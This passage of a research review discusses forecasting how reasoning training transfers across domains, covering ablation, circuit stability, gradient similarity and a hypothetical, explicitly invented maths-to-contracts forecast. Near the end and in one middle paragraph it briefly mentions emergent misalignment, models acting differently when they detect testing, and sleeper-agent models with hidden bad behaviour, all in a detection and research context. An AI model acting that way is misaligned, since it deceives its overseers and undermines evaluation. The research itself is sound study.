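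Keeping only the components that pass an ablation test would have excluded a good predictor. Ablation on familiar data was also a poor guide to ablation on new data. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A feature can therefore help predict transfer even if removing it changes nothing. However, a predictor that isn't part of the mechanism may stop working when something else about the training changes.

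The forecasts failed in three ways. About a third of the nesting models had no head of the expected type, so the method missed them. A quarter of the heads whose preference depends on how a string ends changed their behaviour on the new strings. Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule on the new strings, so a forecast that chose between the two would have been wrong about all of them. These models accepted a string if and only if it began with an opening bracket, although doing so would have caused many mistakes on familiar strings.

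A second experiment used 79 somewhat larger models that turn English statements into questions. To make a question from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model has to move the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary will move "doesn't". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences, where both rules give the same answer. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the correct rule on new sentences, compared with about 67% of all the models, a figure calculated from the published rates. Finding the head therefore improved the forecast only modestly. Disabling these heads had almost no effect.

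This method would be hard to repeat with reasoning models. It needs many trained models and a short list of rules they might have learned, and neither is available for reasoning training. For example, nobody has a list of the rules that a model might learn from 10,000 solved equations and then apply to a contract.

### Circuit stability

A model that adds three-digit numbers in one way and six-digit numbers in another may be more likely to fail on nine-digit ones. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measure. It gives every connection e in a model an importance on a given task:

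c(e) = average of (error without e − error with e)

Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and ranks the connections by their importance to each subtask. The stability is the average rank correlation between pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, the stability is the lowest of these averages. For example, if three connections have importances of 5, 3 and 1 on short additions and 9, 4 and 2 on long additions, their order is the same and the correlation is 1. If their importances on long additions are 1, 3 and 5 instead, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1.

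In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, Sun compared 64 kinds of addition, with one to eight digits in each number. At a cut-off of 0.6, the 64 kinds fell into about five groups. Additions with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

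A test on logical expressions shows that more stability isn't always better. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value, so a good model should use the same circuit with or without them. The model phi-1.5 used different ones, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its value, so a good model should respond to them. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its accuracy held up. Researchers therefore need to understand the task before they can tell whether a difference between circuits is a bad sign.

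None of this is a forecast yet, because Sun trained no models and measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks. The paper's curves relating accuracy to the number of digits fit almost perfectly, but the curve for adding two equally long numbers has three adjustable values and only eight data points. A real forecast would use circuits measured on numbers with up to four digits to predict accuracy on longer ones. To forecast transfer, an investigator could compare a base model's circuits for algebra and for legal questions, and predict that training on algebra will help more with legal questions if the circuits are similar.

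### Other forecasts from inside a model

Predicting how a model will work after training differs from predicting what it will be able to do. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's weights before SFT to estimate which circuits it will have afterwards. On four tasks with a Mistral model, the method's estimates matched the fully fine-tuned model's circuits better than other methods' estimates did. But the model had been trained to do all four tasks perfectly, so the result concerns mechanisms within the training domain.

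*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it, such as ones with different numbers. The paper tests two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using a sample where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used the activations at the end of the question was right 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while it wrote its solution was right 69% of the time. These figures varied between parts of the sample by about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the first method may be little better than chance. If internal signals only weakly predict whether a model will solve an altered version of the same problem, predicting transfer to a different subject is likely to be harder.

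Researchers have had more success predicting a harmful kind of transfer called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to Barez and colleagues, features that represent a persona can predict whether a fine-tuned model will behave this way, and some signals available before fine-tuning also predict how well aligned the model will be afterward. Emergent misalignment may be easier to predict because a change of persona affects nearly every kind of conversation, whereas a gain in legal reasoning may depend on many separate skills.

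### Similar-looking problems can be the wrong guide

The easiest way to predict transfer is to compare the training data with the new task, without examining the model. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They used a language model to generate 2,000 problems from two topics, probability and combinatorics. Half the problems in each topic call for double counting, which means counting the same collection in two ways, and the other half call for finding a quantity that stays the same throughout.

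They then fine-tuned models on one kind of problem and tested them on another. For the test on probability problems that use double counting, they trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems that use double counting and another on probability problems that use the other method. Each of the four kinds of problem served once as the test, once as the same-method training set, and once as the same-topic training set, so one kind being better training data than the others can't explain the overall result.

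Training on problems that shared the test's method beat training on problems that shared its topic in all 20 combinations of model and test, by an average of 10.8 points. For the Qwen model, same-topic training lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, while same-method training raised it by 9.9. The same-topic problems were nonetheless closer to the test problems in vocabulary and on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so choosing training data by similarity would have led to the worse choice.

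The researchers repeated the experiment with geometry and number theory and two other methods. Same-method training again did better in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points. This is good evidence that someone can predict transfer before training, and without an SAE, by looking for tasks solved by the same method. It also counts against the view that such training mainly adds knowledge of a subject, since same-topic training should then have done better.

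But the rule may be harder to apply elsewhere. Goudarzi and colleagues kept a problem only if three language models agreed on which method its solutions used, and most real problems are less clear-cut. They also tested only mathematics and trained only with SFT. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) looked across subjects, using a language model to label each step in solutions to 1,470 tasks as planning, checking, carrying out a step and so on. Carrying out a step was the most common label in all three domains studied, so such coarse labels may not help much in identifying which domains share a method.

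*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) gives another reason for caution about predicting from text similarity. The study examines when developers should include specialised text in a model's original training instead of saving it for fine-tuning. When the researchers varied only the amount of Japanese text, all five similarity measures were good predictors of the benefit of including it early. When they compared music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, different measures placed different domains closest to general text. The only predictor that ranked all three correctly was the model's loss after fine-tuning, which nobody can know beforehand. Even a random ranking of three domains would be right one time in six.

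### Forecasts from the base model

Another simple prediction is that RL will transfer to subjects that the base model's training data covered well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that performance in mathematics, code and science improved after RL on other domains, while performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved little unless the training included them. The paper attributes this difference to base models having seen far more text about the first group. The rule works less well within a subject, since gains were also much smaller on the hardest mathematics and coding tests than on the easier ones.

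Transfer also depends on the model family. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), RL on only eight graph problems raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21%, while Llama models improved little outside the domain they trained on. Part of the Qwen gain could come from format, as may also be true of the smaller model from the same family that Sinii and colleagues trained. The paper also links transfer to how long the model keeps improving on its training problems before its reward levels off, but a developer can see that only after training begins.

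*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain why the base model matters. RL rewards a correct early step only when the model goes on to reach the right answer, so a base model that usually fails later in the chain gets too little reward for its correct early steps. The paper proves that RL can then fail to learn even very simple combinations. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that models gained much more from RL if they already had the component skills. Testing those skills separately could therefore predict, with little compute, how much a model will gain from RL.

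### Gradients and trial runs

A more direct method compares gradients, which give the direction training would move the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and a training step on mathematics would change them by (3, 1). If a step on physics would change them by (2, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.99, so a small step that improves mathematics should also improve physics. If a step on law would change them by (−1, 3), the similarity is 0, and the mathematics step should make almost no difference to law.

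*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses this comparison to decide which domain to train on next. It recalculates the similarities as the model changes, so they don't forecast the result of a full training run. *RISED* (2026) compares how well gradients and a signal based on marking criteria predict which environments a model will improve in after training only on a simulated online shop. It pools results from different points in training but covers only three other environments, so even a strong correlation would rest on very few independent cases.

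Developers can also extrapolate from a small amount of training. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning small models on a task and measuring how much sooner a capability appears with more fine-tuning data. The resulting curve predicts whether the capability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

The same approach could work for transfer. A developer could run the first tenth of a planned RL run, test the model on law and medicine, and assume the trend will continue. This would also predict the direction of the change, which Zhang and colleagues' score can't do. But a short trial can predict the wrong direction. Ren and colleagues saw a dip before an eventual gain in their long SFT runs, so a developer who had stopped during the dip would have predicted a loss.

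## Designing a test that would justify a transfer prediction

So far, forecasts of transfer have come from tiny models, from a handful of subjects, or from people who already knew some of the results. In a convincing test, investigators would name the mechanism that training should strengthen, list the untested domains that use it, and write down their forecast before training the models. They would then measure the models and score the forecast against simpler ones. The order matters because an investigator who has seen the results can usually find some feature that fits them.

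An investigator needs a pilot study to name a mechanism before the main training runs begin. The pilot could be one model trained on mathematics and studied with the methods from the earlier sections. The investigator then predicts transfer in new runs, preferably from other base models.

### Naming the mechanism

A mechanism's name should describe what it does, because its location may differ in the next model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. They may do the same job, form at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to similar components, or lie in similar regions of the space of possible weights.

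Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seeds. The heads consistently formed after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in their development. The layer where they formed varied much more. A mechanism is therefore better described by its function, such as "compares a result with a condition stated earlier", which could apply to any model, than by a location such as "feature 3,021 in layer 14". But these heads are far simpler than any mechanism that checks an argument, and Trott identified them by where they attend without testing their effect on the output.

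A developer deciding whether to start a training run has to generalise from other models, because the trained model doesn't exist yet. Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon make such generalising unnecessary by mapping every new model directly, but those tools wouldn't help with this decision.

A feature's name must also be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs, yet meets all three standards. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for these people could represent the profession or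 the gender, and only text about female doctors or men with other jobs can show which. Similarly, a checking feature found in mathematics might compare any result with any condition, or it might only compare two numbers. Only the first description predicts that the feature will also be active when the model checks a contract with no numbers in it.

A removal test on mathematics can't distinguish between them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches each kind of evidence to the claims it supports. If a feature is active whenever the model is right, that shows only a correlation. If removing the feature lowers accuracy, that supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a further assumption, in this case that the feature does the same job in legal text as in algebra.

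Researchers rarely write such assumptions down. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so the sample isn't representative, but an audit of 30 papers by two human coders supported the same conclusion. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

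### Does the mechanism have to be a cause?

In the bracket experiment by Li and colleagues, some attention heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule even though they hindered it from doing so. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that mechanisms that do contribute to a model's behavior can predict it. The researchers predicted whether a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would answer particular questions correctly after a change that shouldn't affect the answer. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price falls within a given range, and the change replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

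Their best method first locates the part of the activation that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. It then copies that part from the new question into several questions the model has already answered correctly, and checks whether the answers change as they should. If they do, the model has probably computed the intermediate result correctly. On the lira questions, this method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten altered settings.

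However, it did slightly worse than confidence on ordinary questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Huang and colleagues suggest that the subjects share little except the multiple-choice format, so nobody knows much about a common mechanism. This is discouraging for transfer predictions, which also concern many subjects.

Both results can be right because they concern different predictions. Huang and colleagues predicted single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a separately trained model would follow. A transfer forecast could use features that merely accompany transfer or features that produce it. The investigator should say in advance which kind the forecast claims to use, because only the claim that features produce transfer needs to be tested by removing them.

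### Choosing domains and writing the forecast

Shi and colleagues used a test domain to select features, which investigators should avoid. The investigator may read sample questions from the new domain and record the base model's activations on them, but someone else should withhold the trained model's scores until the forecast is final.

The list should also include domains where the investigator expects no gain. Predicting a gain in every cell of Stojanovski and colleagues' transfer table would have been correct 81% of the time, without any knowledge of the models. The most informative domains are pairs that look alike but of which only one requires the mechanism.

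The written forecast should give the size of each expected change, the result that would refute it, and exactly how it will be measured. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely predict what training will produce. The main exception is the final loss, which developers can predict fairly well from a model's size and computing budget. They compare this with Darwin, who predicted in 1862 that a Madagascan orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long must have a moth with a tongue to match, more than four decades before the moth was found.

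Biderman and colleagues also praise research on memorisation that began with the written hypothesis that models are more likely to memorise text they see late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods did. They see this as science working properly, but it also shows why a forecast should specify the method of measurement. A researcher who can change the method after a negative result may keep changing it until the result is positive, so an improved method needs to be tested on fresh training runs.

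Biderman and colleagues point out that a correct forecast could come from fitting a curve to past results without understanding them. They regard the ability to redirect training as a more demanding test of understanding. To apply this test to transfer, an investigator could predict that adding training problems that require checking would raise the score in a new domain, while adding equally hard problems that don't require checking would have little effect.

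### Several runs, several families and random features

If a forecast fails on a single training run, we can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the run was unusual. In the bracket experiment, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples often moved accuracy on new strings by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Li and colleagues expect this variation to be smaller in larger models, but not to disappear. Runs of reasoning training share a base model, which should also reduce the variation, but RL runs can still diverge because each learns from its own random attempts.

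The test also needs to include several model families, because the same mathematics training clearly improved a Qwen model's results on competition problems but barely improved a Llama model's. A researcher who understands the mechanism should be able to predict which base models will benefit.

As a control, the investigator recalculates the forecast before training, using random features that are about as active as the chosen ones. If this version predicts transfer equally well, the forecast didn't depend on finding the right mechanism. After training, the investigator also removes matched random groups of features to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. Otherwise, general disruption to the model's answers could be mistaken for an effect specific to the chosen features.

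### Beating cheaper forecasts

Looking inside a model is worth the trouble only if it improves on forecasts that need much less work. There are at least four to beat:

- **In-domain gain:** models that improved most on mathematics will improve most elsewhere.
- **Base-model score:** domains with more room for improvement will gain more.
- **Text similarity:** domains whose questions resemble the training problems will gain more.
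- **Total drift:** models that moved least from their starting point will do best outside mathematics.

In-domain gain and drift can be measured only after training begins, so predictions based on them have an advantage over a forecast made beforehand. For a fair comparison, the investigator should fit each rival predictor to the pilot results and record its predictions at the same time as the main forecast, leaving blanks for any values that have to come from the training run.

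A simple way to compare forecasts is by their average error:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast / average error of the rival)

Suppose the mechanism forecast predicts gains of 12, 0 and 0 points in three domains, and the actual changes are 9, 2 and −1. The errors are 3, 2 and 1, with an average of 2. A rival forecast of a 4-point gain in every domain has errors of 5, 2 and 5, with an average of 4. The skill is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, which means the mechanism forecast's average error is half the rival's. A skill of zero would mean that analyzing the model's internals had not made the forecast more accurate than the rival.

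### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a forecast correlates at 0.7 with the measured gains. To find the uncertainty, statisticians transform the correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent cases, and transform the two ends back. For r = 0.7, z is 0.867. With 8 domains the margin is 0.877, and with 40 cases it is 0.322.

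| Independent cases | Range for z | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.009 to 1.744 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.545 to 1.190 | 0.50 to 0.83 |

With eight domains, the data are compatible with both a nearly perfect forecast and a useless one. Forty cases rule out a useless forecast but may not be enough to show that the forecast beats a rival. If the rival's correlation is 0.5, its interval over 40 cases runs from 0.22 to 0.70, which overlaps the first forecast's interval. With separate cases for each forecast, an investigator would need about 160 per forecast for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both forecasts on the same cases usually requires fewer cases.

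Forty domains tested on one trained model would not be 40 independent cases, because the same weights produced every score. If that run happened to teach the model to answer multiple-choice questions properly, every multiple-choice domain would rise together. For an average gain, eight scores whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth only

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent scores. A correlation is less sensitive to this problem, since a rise of equal size in every domain doesn't change their ranking. But similar domains still count more than once. If four of the eight are sciences and the other four are humanities, a high correlation may reflect a single fact, that the sciences gained more.

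Repeating the test on more models only partly solves the problem if the domains stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama, engineering changed more than any other domain in both models, so the second model added less evidence than the first. An investigator needs to vary the training data, the base model and the test domains, then estimate uncertainty by resampling whole runs and whole domains. Resampling individual scores would make the result look too certain.

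This test would take a lot of compute, but it is possible. Forty RL runs of the size Maniparambil and colleagues used would take about 22,400 GPU-hours. Smaller models would need fewer.

### A hypothetical forecast, from mathematics to contracts

Nobody has run the following test, and its numbers are invented. In a pilot, an investigator trains a model on mathematics by RL and finds 20 features that become active when the model compares a result with a condition stated earlier. They stay active when the text is rewritten without words like "check" and "wait". Removing these features lowers accuracy in mathematics by 12 points, compared with 2 points for matched random groups.

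The investigator then looks for groups that do the same job in three other base models, A, B and C, and runs those models on contracts without marking any answers. In A and B, the group is active when a later clause conflicts with an earlier definition. In C, it is active only when the conflict involves numbers.

The test has three kinds of multiple-choice question, each with four options:

- **Consistency:** which clause contradicts the definition of "business day"? (None of these questions involves comparing numbers.)
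- **Retrieval:** which clause names the governing law?
- **Legal knowledge:** which clause would a court refuse to enforce?

Models A and B score 55% on consistency, 80% on retrieval and 55% on legal knowledge. The forecast, dated and filed before training, is that RL on mathematics will raise consistency by 8 to 16 points in A and B and by less than 3 in C, and will change retrieval and legal knowledge by less than 3 points in all three. It is also that removing the group will eliminate at least half of the consistency gain, and removing random groups will eliminate at most a quarter.

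All changes are relative to a control that learned only the answer format. Each model gets three training runs, and each kind of question has 4,000 examples, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points when comparing two models. The table shows some possible results for A and B.

| Consistency | Retrieval | Legal knowledge | Consistency gain left after removing the group | Consistency gain left after removing random groups | Conclusion |
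|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +1 | 0 | +4 | +11 | Forecast and explanation both survive |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | Forecast refuted, because nothing transferred |
| +12 | +10 | +11 | +4 | +11 | Forecast refuted, because the gain was general |
| +12 | +1 | 0 | +11 | +11 | Forecast correct, explanation refuted |
| +12 | +1 | 0 | +4 | +5 | Forecast correct, explanation unsupported |

The first result would also count against most of the simpler predictors. In-domain gain is one number per model, so it can't distinguish the three kinds of question. Text similarity would barely distinguish them, because the questions use the same contracts. The base-model score would predict equal gains in consistency and legal knowledge, which both started at 55%. Drift could still differ between the three kinds of question, so the investigator would have to measure it.

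A lawyer who knew nothing about the models could have guessed that practice in checking would help most with consistency questions. The forecast for model C therefore matters most, because it depends on something visible only inside the model. If C also gained 12 points, the investigator would have predicted the right kind of question, but not because of the features.

A single success, even a complete one, would not be enough, because someone guessing at random which of the three kinds of question would improve would be right a third of the time. The investigator would have to repeat the test with other mechanisms and domains.

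### Larger models and longer tasks

Open studies of reasoning training mostly use models of up to about 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics. Leading developers also train models on long tasks with tools. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, for example, describes a 2025 model with particular strengths in coding and "agentic" tasks, where it runs in a loop and uses tools.

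Such training could produce different mechanisms for checking work. A model that solves equations has to check its own steps, but one that writes software can run a test program and read the result. The software-writing model may learn when to call for a check rather than how to do one, which would help little in reviewing a contract without a suitable tool. Broad training also makes it harder to find a domain the model hasn't practised.

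Some evidence suggests that mechanisms carry over between model sizes. Biderman and colleagues cite research that found similar high-level mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training, although the neurons involved changed considerably. This favours forecasts based on a mechanism's function rather than on particular neurons, but it doesn't show that a mechanism found in a 7-billion-parameter model will matter in a much larger one. Testing forecasts on progressively larger models would take less compute than starting with the largest. If a forecast based on 7-billion-parameter models fails at 32 billion, there is little point in trying it on a frontier model.

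Anthropic has published work that used model diffing, which compares the internals of checkpoints, to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model shows this behaviour when it responds to signs that it is being tested. The work shows that a developer can study a commercial model this way. But it tracked a change in behaviour as it happened, whereas a transfer forecast has to state in advance which skills will improve.

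An earlier article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes stage-wise diffing, a method that tracks the features of one dictionary as researchers change the model and the data separately. This helps show whether a feature changed because of the model or the text. The researchers tested the method on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, and isolated features associated with that behaviour. The method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

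Long tasks also produce a great deal to examine. According to another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can contain thousands to millions of SAE feature activations. Many of them concern syntax or the model's specific wording. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers narrowed the search to groups of relevant features by comparing contrasting prompts.

Developers have access to checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which outside researchers lack. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained versions of a model were better predictors of what it would eventually memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. If the same is true of transfer, early checkpoints of a frontier model would be better evidence than any number of small models. But a developer is unlikely to train 40 frontier models to measure a correlation, so most of the independent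 cases would still have to come from small models.
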